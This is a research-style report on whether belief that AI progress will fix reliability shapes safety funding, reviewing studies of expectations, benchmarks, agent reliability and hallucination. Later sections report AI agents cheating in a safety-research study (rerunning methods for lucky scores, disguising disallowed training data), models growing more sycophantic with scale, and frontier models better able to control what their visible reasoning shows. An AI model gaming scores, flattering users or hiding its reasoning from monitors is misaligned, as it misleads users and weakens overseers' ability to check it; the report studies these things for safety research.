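Funders' own accounts cover only a few decisions, mostly to spend money. Sociologists and economists have used interviews, publication records and grant data to study more broadly how expectations and incentives affect what scientists work on. Little of this research concerns AI safety, and none of the studies below measured whether anyone expected AI progress to fix reliability on its own. But they identify several ways a belief could change research, and two of them used methods that could help test for such an effect.

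### How a promise becomes a requirement

The sociology of expectations starts from the idea that a forecast about a technology can help bring it about. Harro van Lente, one of the field's founders, described the process in the 1990s. Researchers promise that a technology will do something valuable. Funders and companies that believe them provide money and start to plan around the technology. The researchers then have to deliver, so the promise becomes a requirement with targets and deadlines. Rivals join because they fear being left behind, which makes the promise look more credible.

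Moore's law is an example. Chip designers, equipment makers and software companies all expected computing power to keep doubling at a regular pace, so each had to plan for the next doubling or fall behind. Their combined effort helped maintain that pace.

*The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) calls expectations "generative" because they guide work, define people's roles and attract investment. *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) says they matter most before a technology reaches the market, when investors must keep paying before anyone can show that it is useful. Inaccurate expectations can still attract investment. The Expectations Network, a group of researchers formed in 2002, notes that early hype often far exceeds what a technology eventually achieves.

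The theory allows for opposite effects on AI reliability research. A company that sells agents by promising that they will soon be dependable gives itself a reason to fund reliability work. But the same promise may lead a charity or a university researcher to think that someone else is already doing the job. Expectations can also produce a commitment that doesn't last. OpenAI's Superalignment pledge had a goal, a deadline and a budget of computing power, but outsiders could not enforce it, and the team lasted less than a year.

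Much of the evidence for the theory comes from case studies of technologies that attracted a lot of attention. These studies can show that promises and money arrived together, but they rarely include a similar technology that attracted few promises.

### The certainty trough

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie proposed that confidence in a technology depends on how close people are to producing it. He developed the idea while studying nuclear missile guidance for his book *Inventing Accuracy*, and returned to it in *The Certainty Trough* (1998). The engineers who estimated a missile's accuracy knew how many assumptions went into the estimates. Officials who were committed to the missiles but only used the estimates were more certain. People who opposed the missiles, or who favoured a rival weapon such as the bomber, were the least certain. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the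 work, the committed users are at the bottom of a trough.

Some of the evidence on AI fits this pattern. Karpathy and Leike, who have both built AI systems, stress how much work remains, while one organisation that rented its models expected the provider to supply robust ones. But Cherny, who is about as close to production as anyone, is very confident about the next model. Many ordinary users are also far from certain, including the developers who told Stack Overflow that they distrusted AI output.

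Developers may differ from MacKenzie's officials because they see the failures. An official could rely on a missile's estimated accuracy for decades without seeing one fired in a war, but a developer finds out within minutes that an agent's code doesn't run. The trough is therefore more likely to appear among executives, investors and grantmakers who read about AI's progress and rarely check its work. The groups also overlap more in AI, where an engineer at an AI company may build models, depend on them every day and own shares in the company.

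If the trough exists among people with budgets, it could affect funding considerably. Suppose the engineers who know a fault best put *d*, the probability of a default solution, at 0.5, and the executive who sets the budget puts it at 0.9. In the earlier two-problem budget, where the competing problem has a *d* of 0.2, verification would get 38 percent of the money by the engineers' estimate and 11 percent by the executive's. To test for the trough, a survey would have to ask builders, buyers and critics of the same system how likely it is to improve by a given date. None of the surveys of researchers and developers did so.

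### What language researchers remember

For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues interviewed 26 natural language processing researchers about how their field had changed. About 69 percent worked in academia and the rest in industry. Each interview lasted about an hour, and all took place between November 2022 and May 2023. The team coded the transcripts for recurring themes, then checked the accounts against authorship, citations and wording in the field's main archive of papers.

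The researchers described a cycle in which, after an important paper, many people apply its method to one task after another, which is quick and likely to succeed. Once the obvious uses run out, more of them study the method's flaws, including bias, inefficiency and the difficulty of understanding how it works. If this is right, research on flaws tends to come late. A rapid series of new models could keep restarting the first phase, and flaws could get less study even if nobody believed they would go away on their own.

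The interviewees disagreed about where scaling belongs in this cycle. Some considered it the easy phase, and one called it "a reliable recipe" for getting more useful behaviour from more resources. A minority thought it was real exploration, because large models had shown unexpected abilities and were hard to build. Many said that others valued scale, but few valued it highly themselves as a research contribution. The 2022 survey of the same field found a similar gap between actual and predicted opinions.

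Some interviewees also described a funder changing what people studied. Senior researchers remembered "patient money" from DARPA, the American military research agency, which had once funded them without asking for specific results. One said this changed under Anthony Tether, who became director in 2001 and wanted to see measured progress every year. Some regretted that ideas that didn't score well immediately then went unfunded. Gururaja and colleagues connect this with the neglect of neural networks until about 2011. Others welcomed the measurements because they exposed elegant methods that didn't work.

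This is evidence that a funder's idea of progress can steer a field, in this case away from the approach that later prevailed. But it relies on memories from twenty years earlier, and several things changed at once. The interviewees had all published at least three papers, and most worked at well-resourced Western institutions. They did not include people who left the field because nobody would fund their work, although those people would know most about this effect.

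### Whether AI research has narrowed

If many researchers share an expectation about which methods will succeed, their topics should become more alike. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, looked for this in 1.84 million papers posted to arXiv up to August 2020. They identified the AI papers and used software that groups words appearing together to sort them into more than 500 topics. They then measured diversity in three ways. One of these, the Rao-Stirling index, has the general form

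$$D = \sum_{i \neq j} p_i\,p_j\,\delta_{ij},$$

where *pᵢ* is topic *i*'s share of the research and δ*ᵢⱼ* is the distance between topics *i* and *j*, which is greater when they rarely appear in the same paper. Two equally popular topics at a distance of 1 give a *D* of 0.5. If one of them grows to 90 percent of the research, *D* falls to 0.18. If they stay equally popular but the distance between them shrinks to 0.2, *D* falls to 0.1.

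Diversity rose strongly after 2012 and levelled off from 2017, both by this index and by a simpler measure of balance. The third measure, which ignores how popular each topic is, rose and levelled off earlier. The stagnation mostly remained when the method changed, but it is a weaker finding than the narrowing in the paper's title. The number of AI papers was also growing so fast that work on a topic could increase while its share shrank.

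Klinger and colleagues also found less diversity in papers with company authors, using samples of equal size. The evidence was weaker when they compared 188 individual organisations, adjusting for how much each had published. The estimate for companies was more than two standard errors below zero in only five of the 18 versions of that comparison. Company papers received about twice as many citations as others after adjusting for topic and year, so companies may influence research well beyond their own.

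The loss of variety does not necessarily hurt reliability research. Companies were more likely than universities to work on one reliability topic, adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a model. Universities did more on health, law and ethics. Verification research may have done worse, because a topic on proofs and automated reasoning belonged to a group of mostly older, symbolic methods whose combined share was falling.

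Klinger and colleagues call their analysis descriptive, not causal, and say they only assumed that companies shape the field. They also accept that some diversity may be unhelpful, for example if academics stick to old methods out of habit. The data can't separate the effect of researchers' belief in deep learning from the effect of its results, which were improving over the same years and gave them a good reason to switch. The data end more than two years before ChatGPT's release.

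### How tools favour some ideas

Researchers may also choose a method because it suits their equipment. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) gives that name to cases where an idea wins because it fits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better. Neural networks are the best-known example. Researchers had many of the key ideas by the 1980s, but could use them on a large scale only in the 2010s, with graphics processors that chip companies had developed for video games. Early results therefore reflected the computers of the time as well as the merits of neural networks. The essay argues from historical examples, which show that this can happen but not how often.

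Gururaja and colleagues found something similar in software. Their interviewees relied on a few shared programs, and one said that "things that software makes easy, people are going to do". In 2021, 46.7 percent of papers in the field's archive cited one language model, BERT, although not all of them used it. The interviewees described good shared software as a kind of hidden funding. It makes some projects much easier, so projects that need different tools become harder by comparison.

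A more recent paper, *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025), applies Hooker's argument to generative AI. It warns that chips designed for transformers, the type of network behind most language models, could lead developers to neglect alternatives such as text diffusion, which might work better in the long run but lacks efficient hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues that researchers can also influence hardware. It advises them to write algorithms for chips that aren't yet widely available, which also gives manufacturers a market to build for. Researchers are likely to follow this advice only if they expect those chips to become available.

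For verification, the hardware lottery is mainly a competing explanation to expectations. Some methods for proving things about neural networks use branching searches that suit ordinary processors better than graphics chips. These methods could lose researchers and money for that reason even if everyone agreed that verification was important.

### Evidence closer to cause

Two studies of American medical research provide stronger evidence about cause. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin examined what happened after 452 eminent life scientists died while still active. They compared 3,076 small research areas where these scientists had worked to 31,142 similar areas whose leading scientist was still alive. Deaths help isolate cause because they change who leads an area and usually have nothing to do with its scientific prospects. Their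 method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the comparison areas from the change in the affected ones, which removes trends common to both.

| Change after the death, relative to comparison areas | Papers | Grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) |
|---|---|---|
| The star's former collaborators | −20.7% | −23% |
| Everyone else | +8.6% | +12% |

Most of the additional papers came from people who had rarely or never worked in the area before. These newcomers worked on the area's central questions but drew on different earlier research. The increase in papers was largest among the very highly cited, at about 38 percent for the top 1 percent.

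The stars had seldom kept outsiders out directly. Only three of the 452 stars had recently sat on an NIH panel that reviewed grant applications, and another three had edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders were reluctant to challenge a leading figure. This part of the argument is less secure, because they did not ask the outsiders and instead inferred it from a stronger effect where the star had been more eminent.

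A well-known AI researcher who declares a problem solved, or hopeless, might discourage newcomers in much the same way, even without controlling any funding. But when a researcher dies, others lose a competitor and a source of help, as well as someone whose opinion influenced them. The study also covers a science made up of many small, separate research areas, and Azoulay and colleagues advise against applying its findings to fields with a different structure. AI safety has far fewer researchers, and they read the same few forums.

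*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) measured how much money it takes to change scientists' topics. The NIH sometimes sets money aside for a named subject and invites applications. Myers compared the wording of each invitation with scientists' earlier papers to see how far each scientist would have to move from their past work, then modelled who applied, allowing for the number of likely competitors. According to the abstract of an earlier version, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), shifting a scientist's topic by one standard deviation took four times the funding, or an extra $1 million a year.

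One standard deviation is a small move. Myers gives the example of a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. The scientist's likely next projects range from testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys to developing a new way of tracking genetic changes in viruses, and the fourfold increase would move the scientist only about half the distance between those two projects. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) explains that similarity to past work affected decisions to apply much more than money did. The extra cost may still be justified, because the targeted grants seemed to attract more productive scientists.

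Later work suggests one reason for the reluctance. According to FQxI's *Risky Business*, Dashun Wang and colleagues studied 26 million papers and 1.7 million US patents and found what they called a "pivot penalty", meaning that the further researchers moved from their earlier work, the less impact their new work had on average.

If AI researchers are equally hard to move to a new subject, a funder's change of mind will affect research slowly. Verification specialists would look for other money before they changed subject, and a new verification programme would at first attract mostly people already doing similar work. But AI researchers may well be easier to move. One piece of laboratory equipment in medicine often costs more than $100,000, while Gururaja and colleagues heard that shared software had cut the time new AI students needed to get started from six months to a few weeks. The interpretability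 teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic both changed direction without waiting for a new generation of staff.

### Rival explanations for a change in funding

Suppose verification's share of AI safety funding fell just as confidence in AI progress rose. At least five other explanations could account for it:

| Explanation | How it could reduce verification funding | Evidence that would help to check it |
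|---|---|---|
| Customer demand | Customers pay for faster agents or human review instead of proofs | Company contracts; whether charities, which have no customers, cut funding too |
| Available staff | Few specialists apply, or grantmakers have no time to look for them | Numbers of applications, vacancies and grantmakers |
| Computing costs | Other research becomes cheaper, or verification needs unusual hardware | The cost of a typical project of each kind, year by year |
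| Politics | A government changes its priorities | Dates of budgets, laws and ministers' requests |
| Justification afterwards | A funder cuts a programme for another reason and then cites AI progress | Forecasts recorded before the decision |

In medical research, the effects of a political request can be mistaken for a change in scientists' expectations. Myers notes that after the Zika outbreak of 2016–17, Congress asked for research on the virus in a spending bill, and the NIH included a Zika vaccine in a broader invitation for applications. Anyone who saw only the resulting grants might have concluded that scientists had become more hopeful about a vaccine. NIH staff also told Myers that they use such invitations to fill gaps in what the agency funds, so a subject may receive money because scientists had shown little interest in it.

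Adjusting for all five explanations could also hide a real effect. Managers who expect the next model to be reliable may stop buying verification tools, which lowers demand. An analysis that held demand constant would remove this part of the expectation's effect along with the unrelated changes in demand.

### A study that could separate them

An experiment with real money would avoid much of this difficulty. The organisers would recruit grantmakers and reviewers from research councils and ask each to estimate *d* for a specific fault, and *s*, the chance that extra research would succeed if the default fails. They would record both estimates before anyone sees a proposal, so that participants could not adjust their beliefs to suit their choices.

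The organisers would then randomly assign participants to read either accurate measurements of how much the fault had shrunk in recent models or an unrelated text of the same length. Everyone would give their two estimates again, then divide £1 million among the same verification proposals and proposals on another problem. The organisers would pay out one participant's division, chosen by lottery, so every choice could have real consequences. Customer demand, staff, computing costs and politics would be the same for both groups, so a large difference between them would have to come from what they had read.

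The budget model predicts how large that difference should be. If the measurements raised the average *d* for verification from 0.5 to 0.7, and the other problem had a *d* of 0.2, verification's share should fall from 38 to 27 percent. A fall of only two points would mean that participants changed their beliefs but barely changed their spending. The evidence might also raise *s* by making participants think AI could help with verification, which would offset some of the fall, so a third group could read only about AI's ability to write proofs. A fourth could read accurate survey results on what other researchers believe, to test whether misjudging the consensus affects budgets.

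The main obstacle is that only a few dozen people worldwide make AI safety grants. If individual answers typically vary by 20 points, the experiment would have only about an even chance of detecting an 11-point difference with 25 people in each of two groups. A hundred in each group would almost certainly be enough, but most of them would have to be people who don't normally make these grants.

A second experiment could test whether a funder's expectations discourage researchers from writing some proposals at all. The funder would randomly assign university departments to receive one of two versions of a call for proposals. Both would offer the same money on the same terms, but one would add that the funder expects general-purpose models to handle many reliability problems within three years. If that sentence reduced the number of verification proposals, the funder's expectation would have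 changed the research before anyone reviewed an application. Myers's comparison of texts could then show how far the remaining applicants had moved from their earlier work. The funder would have to believe the added sentence, and applicants would have to keep their versions to themselves, which would be difficult because researchers in this field discuss their funders openly.

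## Measurements of which failures shrink as models improve

Reliability includes many properties, and they don't all improve together as models get better. A new model may know more facts than the last one but be just as likely to agree with a user who gets a fact wrong. To base an estimate of *d*, the probability of a default solution, on evidence, a funder therefore needs measurements of each failure across many models.

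### Safety benchmarks and general capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how strongly scores on popular safety benchmarks correlated with general capability. The title is the paper's term for presenting a more capable model as a safer one.

The researchers took the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of mathematics, medical knowledge, common sense and similar skills. After putting the tests on a common scale, they used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that best separated the models. This combination captured about 71 percent of the variation across the twelve tests, and a model's value on it is its capability score. They then ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, scored so that higher always means safer, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. The correlation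 is 1 if the rankings match exactly, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if there is no pattern.

For comparison, they note a correlation of about 0.82 between the mathematics sections of two American college entrance exams, which test much the same thing. They treated anything below 0.40 as low. These are some of their results:

| Property | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Judging which actions are ethical | 0.82 |
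| Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer | 0.62 to 0.79 |
| Treating groups alike in decisions about people | 0.33 |
| Calibration | 0.20 (with accuracy) |
| Resisting jailbreaks | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Resisting sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | −0.81 to −0.88 |

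Scores on about half of the benchmarks were closely correlated with capability. The most capable models were better at recognising ethical behaviour, but they behaved somewhat worse in games that rewarded harmful choices. They were also more likely to repeat whatever answer the user seemed to favour.

Ren and colleagues argue from these results that future models will probably improve anyway on benchmarks that follow capability, so safety researchers should move to problems that will persist. This argument applies the 1 − *d* discount, with measured correlations as evidence. But the correlation can be high even when *d* is low. Suppose five successive models avoid a fault in 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18 percent of cases. The correlation with capability would be 1, and the newest model would still fail in 82 percent of cases.

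A correlation also doesn't show that scale caused the improvement, since the companies with the most capable chat models may also do the most safety training. Ren and colleagues partly addressed this by testing base models, which haven't yet been trained to act as assistants. In these models, capability still had a correlation of 0.70 with avoiding misconceptions and −0.66 with resisting sycophancy, so assistant training explains little of either pattern. The jailbreak results are less clear. With 26 models, chance alone typically produces a correlation of about 0.2 in either direction, so values around −0.3 are better evidence that capability didn't help than that it did harm.

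Their criticism of oversight research is less convincing. They found correlations of 0.78 and 0.89 for two sets of questions used in oversight experiments, and concluded that much of this research was really capability work. But the experiments use hard questions to test whether a person can get the truth from a model that knows more than they do. A model's own score only shows how hard the questions are for it, so it doesn't measure how well a person can supervise it.

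All of these results come from models from early 2024 or before, such as Llama 3 and Mixtral. Ren and colleagues recommend repeating the measurements as companies adopt new training methods, because a property that did not correlate with capability in the past may start to.

### Agents' accuracy and reliability

Rabanser and colleagues tested the belief more directly by measuring the reliability of agents built on successive models. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from older ones such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to newer ones such as GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Companies have released stronger models since.

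Each agent attempted two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline and has to change bookings or issue refunds under the airline's rules. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24.

The researchers calculated twelve measures. An agent that completes a task in four runs out of five scores only 0.36 for consistency on that task under their formula. They also checked whether an agent took similar steps and used similar resources each time. Robustness is the success rate under a disturbance divided by the normal success rate, so a fall from 80 to 72 percent gives a score of 0.9.

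For predictability, they used the agents' ratings of their own confidence to measure calibration and discrimination. Discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability.

Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability improved only slightly. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's public leaderboard, gives these scores for the least and most accurate of the 15 agents:

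| Measure | Least accurate agent | Most accurate agent |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 17% | 80% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Consistency | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Predictability | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Discrimination | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Tasks without a rule violation | 67% | 99% |

In these scores, reliability rises with capability, but slowly. Across all 15 agents, the correlation between success rate and overall reliability is about 0.9, which is high even compared with the correlations in *Safetywashing*. On average, a success rate ten percentage points higher goes with only about 0.026 more reliability.

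Most of that gain comes from predictability, which partly measures success itself. Predictability is one minus the Brier score, the average squared gap between the agent's confidence (from 0 to 1) and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). If an agent always claims complete confidence, the gap is 0 when it succeeds and 1 when it fails, so its predictability equals its success rate. Raising its success rate from 17 to 80 percent would raise its predictability from 0.17 to 0.80, even if it got no better at judging its own work. Ren and colleagues had warned that comparing models by Brier score mostly compares their accuracy.

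The most accurate agent in the table fits this description closely. Its calibration and predictability scores nearly equal its success rate, and its confidence is almost useless for telling its successes from its failures. But a highly capable agent can avoid this problem. The top-ranked agent for reliability succeeds 75 percent of the time and scores 0.93 for calibration and 0.75 for discrimination. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that companies have deliberately trained recent models to be better calibrated, but they can't confirm this from outside the companies.

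Measurements of consistency give less support to the belief that AI progress will fix reliability. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task. Agents tended to choose similar actions on each run but in a different order. They also handled broken tools better than reworded instructions, especially on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of the question can lead to an entirely different web search.

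Agents broke fewer rules as they improved, but the remaining violations were not consistently milder. The most common kind was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

Rabanser and colleagues also had to correct their own measurements. The first version of their consistency formula wrongly gave a score of zero to any task on which the runs did not all agree. Some agents could also find GAIA's answers, either in a file they could access or on websites that host copies of the test. Such leaks matter more as agents improve, because more capable agents are better at finding the answers, and if the leak goes undetected, their higher scores can be mistaken for progress.

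Rabanser and colleagues respond to the objection that enough capability makes reliability redundant. They argue that agents are unlikely to reach perfect accuracy soon because researchers keep writing harder benchmarks. This argument is weaker for a business whose tasks stay the same. An airline's refund rules, for example, don't get harder when a new model comes out, and reliability improved more on the airline tasks than on GAIA's open-ended ones.

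### Whether some failures have a floor

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, argues that no amount of scaling can make a model fully reliable on every task, because a prompt may not contain enough information to determine the right answer. If *X* is the prompt and *Y* is the answer the user wants, the task's reliability ceiling is

$$R^{*} = \frac{I(X;Y)}{H(Y)} = 1 - \frac{H(Y\mid X)}{H(Y)}.$$

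Here *H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the answer without the prompt, *H*(*Y*|*X*) is the uncertainty that remains once the prompt is known, and *I*(*X*;*Y*) is the difference between them.

Suppose a company has eight databases, two of them for testing, and an engineer tells an agent to delete "the test database." Identifying one of eight equally likely databases takes three bits of information. The request supplies two of those bits, so the ceiling, which is a share of information, is 2/3. The success rate is lower, because an agent that has only this request will delete the wrong database half the time, however large its model is.

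Majumdar separates the part of the gap between the ceiling and 1 that more context could close from the part that can't be closed. For example, a list of the databases still in use would clarify the engineer's request, but no document could settle which of two poems is better if readers have different tastes. Formal proofs and fully specified programs have no gap if any correct version is accepted.

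The same uncertainty appears as the floor in Majumdar's scaling law,

$$L(N,D) = \max\!\left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}},\, \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right) + H(Y\mid X),$$

where *N* is the size of the model, *D* is the amount of training data, and the other letters in the fractions are constants. Whichever resource is scarcer limits progress, and adding more of either leaves the last term unchanged.

Errors also accumulate over long answers. If each step has a probability of at least ε of an unacceptable error, and no later step can repair it, the chance that an answer of *n* steps is acceptable is at most *e*^(−ε*n*). With ε at 0.001, that limit is 37 percent for a thousand steps and under 1 percent for five thousand. Halving ε lets the model take twice as many steps at the same risk.

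These results depend on strong assumptions. The bound on long answers assumes that errors accumulate and later steps never undo them, but a coding agent can run its program, see that it fails and fix it. Majumdar shows that a perfect checker would slow the decline, and expects checking to work better for code than for poetry because many coding mistakes are visible close to where they occur. The scaling law assumes particular mathematical patterns in the training data and in how models store what they learn.

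Majumdar also acknowledges that nobody can observe the ceiling directly. As an illustration, he compares the best scores on published benchmarks. On mathematics tests where models' scores had stopped diverging, the best scores were near perfect, but on most writing tests they had levelled off well below the maximum. This pattern fits the theory, but imperfect grading of the writing could also produce it.

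The theory gives funders less reason for pessimism about reliability than its title suggests. Context can prevent an agent from deleting the wrong database, and Majumdar calls supplying that context an engineering problem. An agent that lacks the context can still avoid the mistake by asking which database the engineer meant, unless it was trained to guess.

### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces false statements to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to predict text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't infer the ones it hasn't learned. The paper shows that if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model that has completed only this first stage should invent at least about 20 percent of birthdays.

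Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but the scoring rules that engineers on Hacker News blamed discourage this. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 questions out of 100 and has a 25 percent chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It would average 70 points if it guessed and get 60 if it admitted ignorance.

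They propose that each question should state a confidence threshold *t* and that a wrong answer should cost *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A guess with probability *p* of being right is then worth

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* at 0.5, each mistake costs one point. The guessing model's 30 expected mistakes bring its score down to 40, while the honest model still gets 60. With *t* at 0.9, each mistake costs nine points and the guesser averages −200.

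Human ratings are another cause, besides benchmarks. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that people who rate answers during training often prefer confident ones, so a model can earn better ratings by sounding sure.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, gave the right answer 24 percent of the time, a wrong one 75 percent of the time, and no specific answer 1 percent of the time. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini was right 22 percent of the time, wrong 26 percent, and gave no specific answer 52 percent. A ranking by accuracy would put o4-mini slightly ahead, although it made almost three times as many false statements. The newer model made fewer because it declined to answer more often, rather than because it knew more.

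Models' knowledge has also improved. The best models still did poorly on SimpleQA in late 2024, but in July 2026 Majumdar listed it among the tests on which the best models score highly. It is less clear that models have become better at recognising their own mistakes. In the 2026 agent tests, this ability, called discrimination, generally improved on τ-bench but stagnated or got worse on GAIA.

Reducing false statements therefore needed targeted work, but not necessarily money from outside AI companies. Three of the four people who wrote *Why Language Models Hallucinate* worked at OpenAI, which had a commercial reason to fix the problem. Outside money could be more useful for changing how shared benchmarks are scored, because no single company controls them and a company that trains its model to admit ignorance will score lower than a competitor that doesn't.

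### Resistance to attack and ease of oversight

More capable models resist old attacks better, but this can give a false impression of security because real attackers change their methods and can use better models themselves. Ren and colleagues found that scores on fixed collections of tricky questions or images often correlated strongly with capability, with coefficients as high as 0.98. But resistance to jailbreaks did not improve with capability, nor did resistance to images that an attacker adjusts to fool a particular model.

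Boris Cherny's remark about Claude Opus 5 and prompt injection suggests that commercial models are getting harder to attack. But he works for the company that sells the model, and his remark doesn't show how much of the improvement came from scale.

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. The institute says that other oversight methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning. Its finding is consistent with the reasons Anthropic's interpretability team gave that month for changing its priorities.

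This is stronger evidence against the belief that AI progress will fix reliability than slow progress on consistency is, because capability itself seems to cause the problem. However, a model that can hide its reasoning when asked will not necessarily do so on its own.

Using more computing power when a model answers doesn't clearly make its reasoning more faithful. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (Mehta, 2026) tested four models on 100 school mathematics problems, taking the most common answer from several attempts as final. With five attempts instead of one, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 78 to 90 percent, but writing out its reasoning still changed its answer only about half the time.

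Mehta reports that for Claude Opus 4.5, this share rose from 27 to 89 percent while accuracy fell to 74.3 percent. Both figures are doubtful. The model makes each attempt separately, so adding attempts should not change how it reasons in any of them, and a score on 100 problems must be a whole percentage.

### AI systems as safety researchers

Some people expect future AI to do the research that makes AI safe. Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested a limited form of this idea in 2026 through Anthropic's fellowship programme. Their paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, covers ten known failures, including sycophancy, deception, hallucination, jailbreaks and prompt injection.

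Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote the code. It then trained a small open model for about half an hour and received the model's scores on three to five benchmarks before trying again. The agents could see one another's results, but they were not allowed to use test questions or copy a stronger model's behaviour.

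Chen and colleagues scored a method by how much of the gap to a perfect result it closed,

$$\frac{\text{new score} - \text{original score}}{1 - \text{original score}},$$

so a rise from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap. They combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

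The agents reduced all ten failures. Their leading methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety contributed 30 ideas on seven of the failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents overtook the researchers after an average of 6.4 hours. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference.

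Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unequal. The human researchers had up to eight hours to develop a method but could not revise it after seeing how it performed, whereas the agents tried about 150 methods for each failure. The best of many noisy scores is also likely to be inflated by luck. If 150 equally good methods each had a typical measurement error of three points, the top scorer would appear about eight points better than it was. With four human ideas per failure, roughly the average here, the inflation would be only about three points.

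The AI methods also seem to have made the trained models worse at following detailed instructions. Scores fell in all ten cases, by between 9.5 and 12 points in five of them. Each drop was within the margin of error, so the check on general abilities did not flag it. But if the training had no real effect, ten drops out of ten would be about as likely as ten heads in a row, or roughly one in a thousand.

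Monitoring found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, although none of these became a winning method. In most of the 39, the agent reran the same method, hoping for a better score by chance. Some agents tried to disguise training data that the rules did not allow. Claude also did the monitoring, so kinds of cheating it doesn't recognise could have gone uncounted.

In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65 percent on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72 percent for the model Anthropic released. This setup is closer to what companies would need to do, which is use existing models to align more capable ones.

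But people had already identified all ten failures and found ways to measure them, so the agents had clear scores to improve. Such scores would not exist for a failure that nobody has noticed or for research whose results are hard to judge. That research includes much oversight research, as well as the theoretical work that Resolution's funder is betting AI can speed up.

The study is therefore stronger evidence that AI lowers the cost of targeted safety work than that it makes the work unnecessary. Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 they paid researchers. In the budget model, the lower cost raises the chance that companies will fix a measurable fault and the chance that outside researchers can. It also makes good measurements more valuable, since the agents can't start without them.

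### Results by property

"Targeted work" in this table includes work that AI companies pay for themselves.

| Property | Trend | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge and avoiding misconceptions | Improved with scale | Ren and colleagues, on models up to early 2024; later SimpleQA scores |
| Agents' success rates | Improved as models became more capable | Rabanser and colleagues |
| Following the rules of a task | Improved, but the cause is unclear | Rabanser and colleagues |
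| Calibration | Improved, probably through targeted work | Rabanser and colleagues; low correlation with accuracy in 2024 |
| Admitting ignorance | Needed targeted work | Kalai and colleagues; OpenAI |
| Resisting jailbreaks and prompt injection | Needed targeted work | Ren and colleagues on jailbreaks; Chen and colleagues on both |
| Consistency between runs | Needs targeted work; little progress by mid-2026 | Rabanser and colleagues |
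| Telling successes from failures | Needs targeted work; mixed progress by mid-2026 | Rabanser and colleagues |
| Resisting sycophancy | Got worse with scale in 2024; targeted training helped small models in 2026 | Ren and colleagues; Chen and colleagues |
| Lacking dangerous knowledge | Got worse with scale | Ren and colleagues, on models up to early 2024 |
| Ease of monitoring | Got worse as models became more capable | UK AI Security Institute, December 2026 |

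## How past predictions about reliability turned out

A funder who sets *d* at 0.9 for a fault is predicting that it will disappear in time without extra safety funding. AI executives have made similar predictions in public since at least 2023, while some sceptics have predicted that progress would stall. Many of these predictions had deadlines that have now passed, so they can be compared with what happened.

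### The Brier score

The Brier score, which Rabanser and colleagues applied to agents' confidence, also works for people's predictions. For a single prediction it is

$$B = (p - o)^2,$$

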